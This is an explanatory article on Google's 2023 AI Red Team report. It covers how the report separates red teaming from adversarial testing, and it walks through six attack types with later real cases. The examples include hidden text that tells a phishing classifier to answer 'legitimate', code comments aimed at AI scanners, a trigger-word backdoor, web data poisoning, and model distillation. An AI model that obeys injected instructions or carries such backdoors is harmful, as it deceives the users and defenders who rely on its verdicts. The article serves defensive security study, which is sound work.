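# Google's July 2023 AI Red Team report, "Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems"

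## What the report is and how it defines AI red teaming

A red team plays the attacker against its own organisation to find weaknesses and test the people who defend it. Google has run one against its computer systems since 2010. In July 2023 the company described a second, the AI Red Team, which simulates attackers targeting Google's AI systems. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) explains in a little over twenty pages what Google means by red teaming, lists six kinds of attack that the team simulates, and draws lessons from its exercises. Daniel Fabian heads Google's red teams, and Jacob Crisp was then the company's global head of strategic response.

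The report came out on 19 July 2023. Fabian announced it in a short post on Google's company blog, and SiliconANGLE's *How Google's AI Red Team is shaping the future of cybersecurity* (2023) covered it the same day. According to *The Prompt* (2023) by Phil Venables, then chief information security officer of Google Cloud, Google released the report at the Aspen Security Forum, a yearly conference on national security and foreign policy in Colorado. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sat on a panel there that day about the promise and risks of AI, and named red teaming as a recent addition to the company's security work (Aspen Security Forum, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

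### The framework behind it

Fabian and Crisp wrote the report to support the Secure AI Framework, or SAIF, which Google had released six weeks earlier, on 8 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). SAIF is a set of recommended practices for any organisation that builds or uses AI. In its launch post Google divided them into six elements:

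- extend existing security foundations to AI;
- bring AI into the work of detecting and responding to attacks;
- automate defences;
- keep controls consistent across the organisation;
- adjust those controls through constant testing;
- assess the risks of an AI system within the business process around it.

That post covers red teaming in one sentence, under the element on testing, and the July report expands on it. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's second version of the framework, which covers AI agents. CoSAI (2025), an industry coalition that Google launched with other companies in 2024, took over the framework's data on AI risks.

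SAIF starts from the idea that the security practices used for ordinary software apply just as much to AI. Fabian and Crisp expect most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats: attempts to read secret information, tamper with data or programs, or knock out a service. They give no figures to support this forecast. They add that new technology, such as large language models (models trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language), also brings new weaknesses that need new defences. The forecast fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the report, which says most about attacks they expect to be in the minority, because they deliberately chose six that go beyond a traditional red team's repertoire.

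### From war games to Google

Fabian and Crisp take their history of the term from Micah Zenko's 2015 book *Red Team*. According to Zenko, it arose within the US military during the Cold War. He traces it to the early 1960s, to war-gaming based on game theory and to simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed and the Pentagon used to evaluate strategic decisions. Red stood for the Soviet Union and, more loosely, any adversary. In a typical exercise, a blue team played the United States and defended.

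Zenko uses the term more broadly than Google does. He recommends red teaming to organisations of every kind to correct their decision-makers' biases. A reviewer for NDU Press (2017), the press of the US National Defense University, praised his book but found "a small problem of definitions". Computer security adopted the adversarial part of the practice. In that field, a red team breaks into its own organisation's systems to see whether the defenders notice and respond properly.

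Google's security red team began as a "20% project", something employees may pursue alongside their main work, according to an earlier Google post about the team. Fabian and Crisp copied parts of their description from that post almost word for word, including the range of adversaries the team imitates, from government hackers to lone criminals and disloyal employees. ZDNET's *Hacking AI?*, published in August 2023, dates the much younger AI Red Team to about a year and a half earlier, around the start of 2022. According to his interview with Help Net Security, *Google’s AI Red Team* (2023), Fabian leads both teams, and they often work on exercises together. The AI Red Team differs from the security red team in that its members know how to attack machine-learning models.

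For its scenarios, the team draws on Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns; Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks serious attackers; and research into new attacks at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Fabian and Crisp write that this helps to produce exercises that closely resemble what the intelligence teams see in the real world. But within weeks Fabian told The Register, in remarks quoted by ZDNET, that there was "not a huge amount of threat intel available" on real adversaries who target machine learning. He told Help Net Security that the team filled the gap with its own view of what attackers might target in the future. Nearly three years later, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, still wrote of the "fortunate rarity (so far)" of real attacks on AI. A good part of what the team simulated in 2023 must therefore have been informed guesswork rather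 than imitation of known attackers, though that is a sensible way to prepare.

Fabian and Crisp give the team a single mission, to simulate attackers who target AI deployments, and four goals:

1. Assess what simulated attacks would do to users and products, and find ways to make both more resilient.
2. Examine new AI detection and prevention capabilities in Google's core systems, and look for ways around them.
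3. Use the results to improve detection, so that defenders notice attacks early, and give those defenders practice in handling a real one.
4. Raise awareness, both among developers who put AI into their products and among the people who decide how much to spend on security.

The last goal is partly to persuade people inside Google. Fabian told Help Net Security that the team writes up its attacks as engaging stories because such stories attract attention and investment.

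### Red teaming and adversarial testing

By 2023 people in the field were using "red teaming", "adversarial simulation" and "adversarial testing" in different ways, and Fabian and Crisp explain how Google uses them. Red teaming generally means "end-to-end adversarial simulation", in which the team plays an attacker "trying to achieve a specific goal in a specific scenario". End-to-end means that the exercise covers every system the attacker goes through to reach the goal, and the AI model may be only one of them. Because the goal is specific, the team can tell whether the attack succeeded.

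Fabian and Crisp describe adversarial testing as "much more atomic" than red teaming. A tester tries individual attacks on one part of a larger system. With language models, this often means searching for prompts that make the model produce something it should not. Fabian and Crisp assign this work to the engineers who build a product. They call automated adversarial testing a foundation of SAIF, and want red teaming to supplement and improve it.

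Fabian, Brunner and two colleagues included the contrast in a talk for DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. The schedule of the AI Village, the part of the conference devoted to AI, lists it as a Saturday keynote. Their slides, *AI red teaming tradecraft*, put one example of each practice side by side. The example of adversarial testing is prompting a model for toxic or biased output. A tester tries one prompt after another and notes which ones draw an answer that the safety policy forbids. Engineers can then retrain the model or add a filter, and rerun the prompts that worked. This testing doesn't require anyone to consider who would write such a prompt in earnest or what they would gain by it.

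Their example of red teaming is a crime group that mounts coordinated attacks to get past abuse prevention based on machine learning. The slide gives no further detail, but the exercise is easy to imagine. Suppose the group wants to run a mass email scam and must get its messages past a classifier (a model that sorts messages into acceptable and abusive). The group has money and a stock of stolen accounts, but no access to Google's internal systems. The red team, playing the group, might send small batches from many accounts to learn what the classifier lets through, rewrite the messages accordingly and then start the full campaign. Google would find out whether the classifier failed, whether some other defence caught the pattern of accounts, and how long the people on duty took to react.

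Red teaming and adversarial testing use overlapping techniques. Someone who fed altered messages to the same classifier one at a time to see which ones it missed would be doing adversarial testing; in the exercise, that is one step toward a working scam. Eliciting toxic output could likewise be part of a red team exercise if the team played, for example, a group that wanted to embarrass a company and had to get the output in front of an audience. A red team exercise takes a lot of work and follows only one attacker with one aim, while a tester with automated tools can try thousands of prompts but learns little about what happens after one succeeds.

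Brunner and colleagues build each red team scenario on three questions: who is the attacker, what are their goals, and what capabilities do they have? Capabilities limit which attacks are possible. An outsider who can only type into a chatbot cannot alter the model's files, whereas an employee on the right team might. The goal matters because the team assumes that attackers "act rationally and economically". If an attacker could steal a model more easily with an engineer's password than with a machine learning attack, the simulated attacker should steal the password. Fabian told Help Net Security that once the scenario is set, the team works out how a real adversary might reach the goal, usually through several attacks in succession. The AI Red Team often has to do research first to make an attack from the academic literature work in practice, whereas a traditional red team can often exploit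 a weakness as soon as it finds one. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe the same opening questions in 2026.

Later Google documents use "red teaming" more loosely than the 2023 report does. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) distinguishes security-focused red teaming, which simulates real attacks, from content-focused red teaming. In a statement to the OECD, Google (2025) listed the AI Red Team beside a separate Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for weaknesses before a product launches. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) defines red teaming as "unstructured, adversarial testing" for risks that standard evaluations might miss. This definition combines red teaming with adversarial testing, which Fabian and Crisp had tried to keep separate, so readers have to check which team a Google document means by "red teaming".

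### What the report leaves out

Fabian and Crisp call red teaming "only one tool in the SAIF toolbox" and name other practices that an organisation still needs: penetration testing (attempts to break into a particular system), vulnerability management (finding and fixing known flaws), quality assurance, security audits, and a development process with security built in. AI red team exercises also do not replace traditional red team exercises.

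The report says much less about results. It does not say how many exercises the AI Red Team had run, how often its attacks succeeded, or how often the defenders noticed. It also describes no real exercises. Its scenarios are invented, such as one about a student who tricks an automatic grader, and its few research findings come from published papers. Yet it cites early indications that investment in this work is "highly successful", and says that past exercises helped to anticipate attacks "we now see on AI systems", without naming one. When Help Net Security asked about collaboration between the two teams, Fabian replied that he could not speak about specific exercises and offered a fictional one.

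Readers have to take Google's word for the claim of success. A company has good reason not to publish weaknesses it hasn't fixed, but totals would reveal very little. The AI Red Team presumably had figures in 2023, since Brunner and colleagues list collecting data across exercises among its roles. Google has since published a total for its other team, the Content Adversarial Red Team, which completed over 350 exercises in 2025 according to Google's 2026 progress report.

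The report also omits the limits on what the team may do, which affect how realistic an exercise can be. Fabian and Rosenblatt described these limits in 2026. The team may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and it never touches real customer data, so it sets up artificial accounts as targets. Real criminals do all of these things, and an exercise cannot test how well Google would withstand an attacker who bribes an employee.

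### How the blog post differs

Fabian's blog post summarises the report with several changes. He added content abuse red teaming by Trust and Safety, the Google department that deals with harmful content and misuse, to the team's sources of insight. He also ended by recommending, as the report does not, that every organisation run regular red team exercises to help secure critical AI deployments in large public systems. The report describes how Google's AI Red Team feeds its work into research and product development, and Fabian urges other organisations to do something similar.

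More importantly, Fabian left out the definition of red teaming, its contrast with adversarial testing, the "run-of-the-mill" premise, and the list of practices that red teaming cannot replace. Google's guide for developers explains adversarial testing and refers readers to this post for more, but the post doesn't explain how adversarial testing differs from red teaming.

He also shortened the lessons in a way that makes them more reassuring. He cut the words "against many attacks" from the report's statement that traditional security controls can significantly reduce risk. He kept the point that defenders can detect many attacks on AI in the same way as traditional ones, but cut the warning that follows it in the report, that prompt attacks (instructions to a language model that an attacker slips into its input) and problems with content may require "layering multiple security models". Royal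 Hansen, Google's vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering, included the warning when Venables interviewed him about the report that week, but said "safety models" instead.

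## The six kinds of attack the report describes, and which have since been seen

Fabian and Crisp drew their list from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Researchers had published hundreds of papers on the subject over more than a decade. Some of the attacks they described work only in the lab. Others look harmless there but become serious once a company builds the model into a product that can reach sensitive data.

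From this research, Fabian and Crisp chose six attacks that they considered "most relevant and realistic" for real adversaries, citing threat intelligence and Google's experience of building AI. They don't explain why they chose each attack or which ones they rejected. They call these attacks TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), the security field's term for how attackers behave. They refer readers to MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, for a longer catalogue.

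A few weeks later, in their DEF CON slides, Brunner and colleagues sorted the same six attacks into three pairs and called them "Classic Risks with an ML Spin":

- **Untrusted input** (prompt attacks and adversarial examples): the attacker gives a working model something misleading to process.
- **Supply chain** (backdoors and data poisoning): the attacker tampers with the model, or with the data it learns from, before people use it.
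- **Leaks** (training data extraction and exfiltration): the attacker gets private data out of the model, or takes the model itself.

### Prompt attacks

An application built on a language model usually sends the model one block of text, which combines the developer's instructions with material from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page. If that material also contains instructions, the model may follow them. In the report's main example, a webmail service asks a language model to label each incoming email "phishing" (a fraudulent message from someone posing as a trusted sender) or "legitimate". A scammer adds a paragraph in white letters on a white background, telling the model to choose "legitimate". The recipient sees nothing odd, and if the model complies, the email gets through. The scammer only has to suspect that an AI will check the email and, as Fabian and Crisp point out, loses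 nothing if the trick fails.

Brunner and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a common attack in the early 2000s, in which people typed database commands into web forms and vulnerable websites ran them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model takes in both as a single stream of text, so the same fix isn't available.

Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, reports real attempts at prompt injection on public web pages. The company's analysts searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for familiar phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Gemini, Google's AI model, to assess whether the text was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt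 injection. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to recommend their business. Others wanted to keep AI away, including one who lured AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others would have deleted all the files on a user's computer if an assistant had carried them out.

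The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the starting number may have been very small. The analysts mostly found individual website owners experimenting, and saw few signs that attackers were using the more advanced data-stealing prompts that researchers published in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at Forcepoint, a security company, found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Google's search left out most social media and could not have caught the attack in Fabian and Crisp's example, which arrives by email.

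Around the time Google published its search, a criminal group known as UNC6780 or TeamPCP began doing something very close to that example. The group plants password-stealing malware in the public collections from which programmers download ready-made code. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks and reports on real attackers, covers it in the September 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, the group wrote text addressed to language models into the comments of its malicious code, to make AI security scanners fail or skip the code. Comments are notes for human readers, and a computer ignores them when it runs the program. Like the white letters in the email, they are easy for the attacker to add, and they target a model that decides whether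 something is dangerous.

GTIG's analysts told The Hacker News, for *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), that this technique appeared in the malware the group had used since April 2026 but not in the version before it. Mitchell doesn't say how many scanners it fooled.

UNC6780 also targeted AI coding assistants by hiding files in the project folders they read, to get them to run the group's scripts. In the report's examples, a fooled model only gives a wrong verdict, but a fooled coding assistant can run the attacker's program on the victim's computer. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) counts more than half a dozen methods that the group used to exploit AI tools and open-source software.

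### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that seems normal to a person but reliably makes a model give a wildly wrong answer. Fabian and Crisp mention a picture that plainly shows a dog but a model labels a cat, and a recording that a transcription model turns into completely different words.

In their main example, a website compares uploaded photos with a list of celebrities and shows the matches in a gallery. The attacker wants to be in the gallery, and can download an open-source version of the model that the website uses. They take a photo of themselves and apply the "fast gradient sign method" to calculate a layer of what looks like noise. With the noise added, the model takes them for a celebrity. Fabian and Crisp name the method without explaining it. Its standard form is one line:

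$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original photo, written as a list of pixel values, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered one. The correct label is $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. $J$ is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ measures, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of this number, $+1$ or $-1$ (or 0 if the pixel makes no difference). $\varepsilon$ is a small number that sets how far each value moves.

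Nearly every pixel value shifts by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction makes the model more wrong. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but developers adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss, while the attacker adjusts $x$ to raise it. Each shift is too small to notice, but the effects add up across the photo's many pixel values. As written, the formula only pushes the model away from the right answer. To pass for a particular celebrity, the attacker would use that celebrity's label as $y$ and subtract the noise instead of adding it.

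The calculation requires the model's parameters, which an attacker often can't get. In Fabian and Crisp's second example, a social network uses a private model to block unsafe photos. The attacker alters images using a substitute model, because an image that fools one model often fools another, and tries several until one gets past the filter. The harm depends on what the model is for, since a banned photo on a social network can hurt people, while a stranger in a celebrity gallery is a nuisance.

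Adversarial examples computed from a model's gradients are still known mainly from research. Spammers have for decades altered their messages by trial and error to get past filters, and an attacker who can succeed that way has little reason to compute gradients.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave as the attacker wants when its input contains a certain word or feature, called the trigger. In the report's example, developers have fine-tuned a language model (trained it further for a particular task) to grade essays. They guarded it against prompt injection but forgot to restrict access to the model itself. A student finds the model and adds a few more rounds of training, so that it always gives the best grade to an essay containing the word "Serendipity". The model grades all other essays as before, so a teacher checking a sample of grades would probably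 notice nothing. Fabian and Crisp also describe a more serious version, in which a model that detects abuse always answers "SAFE" when the input contains the trigger.

The student needs write access to the model. An outsider would normally have to break in or get help from an employee, unless they can persuade the victim to download a model that the attacker has already changed.

In the report's other example, the attacker uses such a download to run code on the victim's computer. Many file formats store a model as a series of operations for the computer to run, so someone who can edit the file can add more. The attacker uploads a model that supposedly rates the photos on your hard drive by how attractive they are, and anyone who loads it also runs the hidden code, which might install malware. Safer formats still leave some danger, because the software that loads models may have bugs that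 a malicious file can exploit. Fabian and Crisp conclude that a model is effectively "code" and needs the same protection as other software.

Attackers have since used the same trick as in the photo-rating example, but with a newer kind of download in place of a model. Mandiant cites researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, who in February 2026 found malware disguised as "skills" for OpenClaw, an AI agent. Skills are add-on packages that help an agent with particular tasks. The malicious ones carried programs that steal passwords or give an outsider remote control. Backdoors with a trigger word, like the student's, are still known mainly from research.

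### Data poisoning

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data. In a second version of the grading story, the attacker gains access to the essays that the developers will use for fine-tuning and inserts "Serendipity" into all those with the best grade. The model learns to associate the word with good grades. This works much like the student's backdoor but may be less dependable, since the word counts in an essay's favour without necessarily overriding everything else.

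An attacker who can't reach the company's files can publish something on the web and wait for the company to collect it. Fabian and Crisp imagine someone who buys expired domains that used to carry articles about a politician and fills them with more positive material, so that a language model trained on the web always describes the politician favorably. They add that, according to recent research, an attacker needs to control only 0.01% of a dataset to poison a model.

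But *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which the report links to, is mainly about whether an attacker could get bad data into a web-scale dataset at all, and what it would cost. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60. The makers of such datasets publish lists of web addresses and leave others to download the pictures, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list controls what later users download from it. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, which would keep the edits even if moderators undid them minutes later.

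The claim that 0.01% is often sufficient comes from earlier work by Carlini and Terzis on models that learn from images and captions. They assumed an attacker who could change both, whereas the buyer of a lapsed domain can change only the images. Fabian and Crisp applied the threshold to a different kind of model, a language model that learns from articles.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute later tested poisoning on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with malicious documents mixed in. It took 250 documents to compromise the models at every size, even though the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They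 saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage the attack on the essay grader exploits.

If this holds generally, a percentage is the wrong way to measure the danger. Suppose a document averages 1,000 tokens. The smallest dataset then contains 6 million documents, and 0.01% of that is 600, the same order of magnitude as the number the researchers needed. The largest contains 260 million, and 0.01% of that is 26,000, about a hundred times as many as they needed. The report's figure was therefore much too high for a large language model. It is less clear what happens with the biggest commercial models, since the study stopped at 13 billion parameters.

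In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and the evidence since then still comes mainly from experiments. When GTIG's analysts spoke to The Hacker News about "poisoning" the workspaces of AI assistants, they meant files that UNC6780 had planted, which are unrelated to training data.

### Training data extraction

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. To exploit this, an attacker only needs to be able to use the model. Fabian and Crisp describe a model trained on people's emails to complete sentences in new ones. When someone types that John Doe has been missing a lot of work and has not come to the office "because…", the model adds that he was interviewing for a new job, which it learned from emails in which John told friends about his search.

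Their evidence comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had it generate a large amount of text, then picked out passages to which GPT-2 gave a much higher probability than expected from a comparison, such as with a second language model, which hints that GPT-2 had seen the passage before. Of 1,800 candidates, over 600 were verbatim copies from the training data. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

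Fabian and Crisp write that the researchers extracted such details for several individuals, "even though the data was only mentioned once in the training data". This is a stronger claim than Carlini and colleagues made. They wrote that examples of the kinds they extracted appeared in just one *document* each, and they counted a string once per document, however often it occurred there. The person whose full contact details they highlight appeared in "just a few documents". OpenAI had also run GPT-2 through its training data about 12 times, so the model was trained repeatedly even on a phrase that occurred only once. The paper therefore doesn't support Fabian and Crisp's further remark that models can memorise content "even if they only saw the input once", though that may be true of other models.

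The attack also recovered very little. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which extended this research to commercial systems, puts the verified amount at about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. According to the paper, the true amount might be larger, because earlier researchers had no good way to check what a model had copied. Even a small share can do harm if it includes a password, and Carlini and colleagues found that larger models leaked more. But the evidence for this attack, too, comes mainly from researchers.

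### Exfiltration

Exfiltration means stealing the model. Fabian and Crisp describe two ways to do it, and both have since become real problems.

One attack is to imitate a model through its API, the interface through which paying customers send it requests. In the report's example, the attacker opens a website offering the same service as the victim. Whenever a visitor asks something new, the site forwards the question to the victim's model and stores the answer. With enough of these questions and answers, the attacker can train a model that performs very similarly. This technique, called distillation, is common and legitimate, but Google's terms of service forbid using it on Gemini without permission, and GTIG regards such use as theft.

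The February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The attackers were apparently trying to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the attempt as it happened. GTIG attributed the distillation attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world, and had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks. By September, according to Mitchell, GTIG reported that coordinated campaigns occurred regularly and that some involved more than 100 million prompts, covering images, audio and video as well as text. The attackers used proxies, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts to hide.

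That is a thousandfold difference in seven months, but both figures describe individual campaigns, and GTIG didn't present the February one as the largest it had seen. The total across all campaigns may have grown much less. In the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) puts the scale at billions of tokens over "millions" of exchanges. That is hard to reconcile with 100 million prompts in a single campaign, unless the agencies and Google were counting different things.

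The other way to steal a model is to copy its files. In the report's example, the attacker sends a phishing message to an engineer at a competitor, gets into the company's network, reaches a colleague with access to the model and copies it to their own server. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. Fabian and Crisp wrote in 2023 that "we're already seeing these types of attacks happening", and linked to a news story about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model that March. That was a weak example, because Meta was already giving copies of LLaMA to approved researchers when it leaked, so nobody needed to break in.

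Two more recent cases are better examples. Mitchell reports that Mandiant investigated a case in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them unless it paid a ransom. Attackers also stole source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI, and used them for extortion. Fabian and Crisp had imagined a business rival who wanted to use the stolen model or publish it. An extortionist doesn't need the model to be useful, as long as the victim will pay to keep it private.

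## The report's lessons: pair security experts with AI experts, and use classic controls

Fabian and Crisp draw four lessons from the AI Red Team's recent exercises:

1. A traditional red team can make a start, but attacks on AI soon get complicated, and expertise in AI then helps. "When feasible", red teams should work with both security and AI specialists.
2. Acting on what a red team finds can be difficult, and some attacks may have no simple fix.
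3. Against many attacks, traditional security controls, such as properly locking down systems and models, "can significantly mitigate risk". This applies especially to keeping models free of tampering, and so to data poisoning and backdoors.
4. Defenders can detect many attacks on AI in the same way as traditional ones. Others, such as prompt attacks, may require several layers of defence. It still makes sense to check and clean both what goes into a model and what comes out.

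The lessons use "many", "some", "can" and "may" so often that they are hard to dispute. It is more useful to ask which attacks they hold for. The second lesson also seems unfinished. Fabian and Crisp warn about fixes, then turn to Google's long experience with AI without telling readers what to do about a weakness they can't repair.

### Pairing hackers with AI specialists

To plant a backdoor in a model that a company trained itself, an attacker must be able to change the model. Fabian and Crisp see two kinds of attacker who could do this: a malicious insider, or an outsider skilled enough to break in and move through the network to the systems where the company builds its models. Traditional red teams know how to break in, but most have never altered a model. Fabian told Help Net Security that people with both skills are hard to find, so Google pairs hackers with specialists in attacking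 models.

In Fabian's fictional exercise, the security red team first compromises an employee and gains access to internal systems. He suggests an attack like the one in Google's documentary series about its security teams, which involved a plasma globe (a novelty lamp). The AI Red Team then uses that access to put a backdoor into a model.

He doesn't elaborate, but suppose the target is a model that detects abuse. The first employee probably has no right to change it, so the security team has to gain access through a colleague who does. The AI team then trains the model a little further, until it outputs "SAFE" whenever the trigger appears. It has to mix in enough ordinary examples to keep the model's other answers the same, because a drop in accuracy might reveal the attack. Afterwards, Google would know whether anyone noticed the stolen account, the unusual access or the altered model.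 The security team alone could have shown only that an attacker could reach the model, while the AI team alone would have had to assume that access without knowing how hard it was to get.

Fabian and Crisp also thought future attackers would likely combine traditional methods with attacks on AI. UNC6780 has since done so by taking otherwise ordinary password-stealing malware and adding text meant to mislead AI scanners.

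Not every system needs both kinds of expert. In their DEF CON slides, Brunner and colleagues say a traditional red team may be enough for APIs that give access to a model. For model development, they want a traditional red team to attack the infrastructure and supply chain, the AI red team to take part in research that anticipates threats, and someone to run adversarial tests on the models. They call for a full combination of traditional red teaming, AI red teaming and adversarial testing only when a company builds a model into a product.

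The slide gives no reasons for its advice, and the advice on APIs looks too relaxed. An API does resemble other online services in many ways, with accounts and passwords to steal, whereas a product may connect the model to people's email. But attackers can also extract training data or distil a model through an API without breaking into anything, and a traditional red team is unlikely to know how to test for either.

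### How much AI expertise an attack takes

Microsoft has published more than Google about what its AI red team found. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations, and one of its eight lessons is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". The would-be celebrity in Fabian and Crisp's report uses a gradient-based method to alter a photo. Microsoft's team found that basic techniques often worked as well as such methods, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods also require a lot of computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give.

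In one operation, the team tested a model that takes both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions onto a picture. Another operation went through several steps:

- Using prompts in a language that is rare in training data, the team identified internal functions of the application.
- It then used a prompt injection to have the model write a script that ran those functions.
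- Finally, it executed the script and extracted users' private data.

The team wrote all the prompts by hand. The work required people who could see how a model's output might become a program running on someone else's computer, but it didn't require advanced mathematics.

A third case had little to do with AI. A video-processing service that used generative AI relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to make the service connect to internal systems. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network. Testers who only tried to mislead the model would have missed this flaw.

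These cases support the advice to test whole systems with security experts on the team, and count against the idea that attacks on AI quickly become too complex for those experts. But a team that starts with simple attacks and succeeds learns little about how much expertise a better-defended system would demand. Knowledge of models also helped Microsoft's testers choose what to try. For example, larger models can often read instructions in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, while smaller ones may not understand it at all, so a tester who knows this won't waste time on encoded attacks against a small model.

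Fabian has also come to place less emphasis on deep AI expertise. In 2023 he told Help Net Security that attacking machine-learning systems requires "a very deep and detailed understanding" of the technology. By March 2026, he and Rosenblatt were reassuring red teams that many attacks, including prompt injection, "don't require a PhD in CS and Math". They consider an attacker's mindset the most important asset, and most red teams already have it.

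The report compares attacks on AI to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information. A traditional exploit usually works the same way every time, but a model may refuse a request and then grant it when the attacker rephrases it, or even repeats it word for word. Testers therefore need many attempts to estimate how often an attack succeeds. Traditional red teams are used to persuading people and being patient, but they may be less familiar with the statistics.

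Even so, Fabian and Rosenblatt call it critical to combine security and AI expertise whenever possible. Their reasons are good, but they apply to some work more than others. Planting a backdoor that nobody notices and building tools that search for weaknesses automatically are still jobs for someone who understands training. Google DeepMind (2025) described looking for prompt injection flaws by hand as slow and inefficient, which is one reason its specialists built a system that constantly attacks Gemini. But a good security team can probably learn what it needs as it goes for a first round of prompt injection tests on its company's own chatbot. Attackers need less expertise too. Fabian (2026) observes in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that AI now gives less skilled groups techniques once reserved for elite ones.

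### One profession or two

A company may not need separate teams for the two kinds of expert. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and that the two should merge. They point to a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software.

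The review covers published papers, but company red teams publish little of their work. Google's two teams share a leader and often work together, and Microsoft's team attacks ordinary software as well as models. The gap between the fields may therefore be smaller in practice than in the published papers, at least at the largest companies.

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and reward programmes for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through a model or the software around it. Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. They add that cyber red teaming has already absorbed the internet,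 cloud services and connected devices.

The reply is convincing about attackers, but it doesn't cover everything called AI red teaming. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a distressed user does harm without any attacker, and knowing how to break into a network is little help in judging its answers. Sinha and colleagues accept this in part, since they advise teams to consult psychologists and other specialists about such harms. The case for a single discipline is strong for the narrower job that Fabian and Crisp describe, which is simulating attackers. They don't go that far, but their advice is compatible with it. A company too small for two teams could follow their advice by adding a machine-learning specialist to the team it has.

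### What classic controls cover

Fabian best illustrated the third lesson in a remark to The Register, quoted by ZDNET. He said that backdoor attacks are "very ML-specific" and that modifying a model in this way takes a lot of expertise, but that the defences are "very much classic security best practices", such as locking down access and guarding against malicious insiders. Access restrictions block an unauthorised change to a model whatever the change would have done, so the defender doesn't need to match the attacker's knowledge. This is helpful because backdoors are hard to find by testing.

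A company can't prevent other attacks by restricting access. The table draws on Fabian and Crisp and on Google's *Risks*, a catalogue on the SAIF website that lists controls for each risk.

| Attack | Controls | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | Restrict who can change a model; check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it | Insiders with legitimate access; downloaded models that already contain a backdoor |
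| Data poisoning | Protect stored training data in the same way; filter new data | Poisoned web pages that pass the filter |
| Exfiltration | Restrict access to model files; limit how much each customer can use the API | Stolen staff accounts; imitation through many fake customer accounts |
| Training data extraction | Remove private data before training; use privacy techniques during it; filter answers | Private details that were missed; answers that reveal them in other words |
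| Prompt attacks | Check input and output; train the model to resist known attacks | New wordings that neither the checks nor the model recognise |
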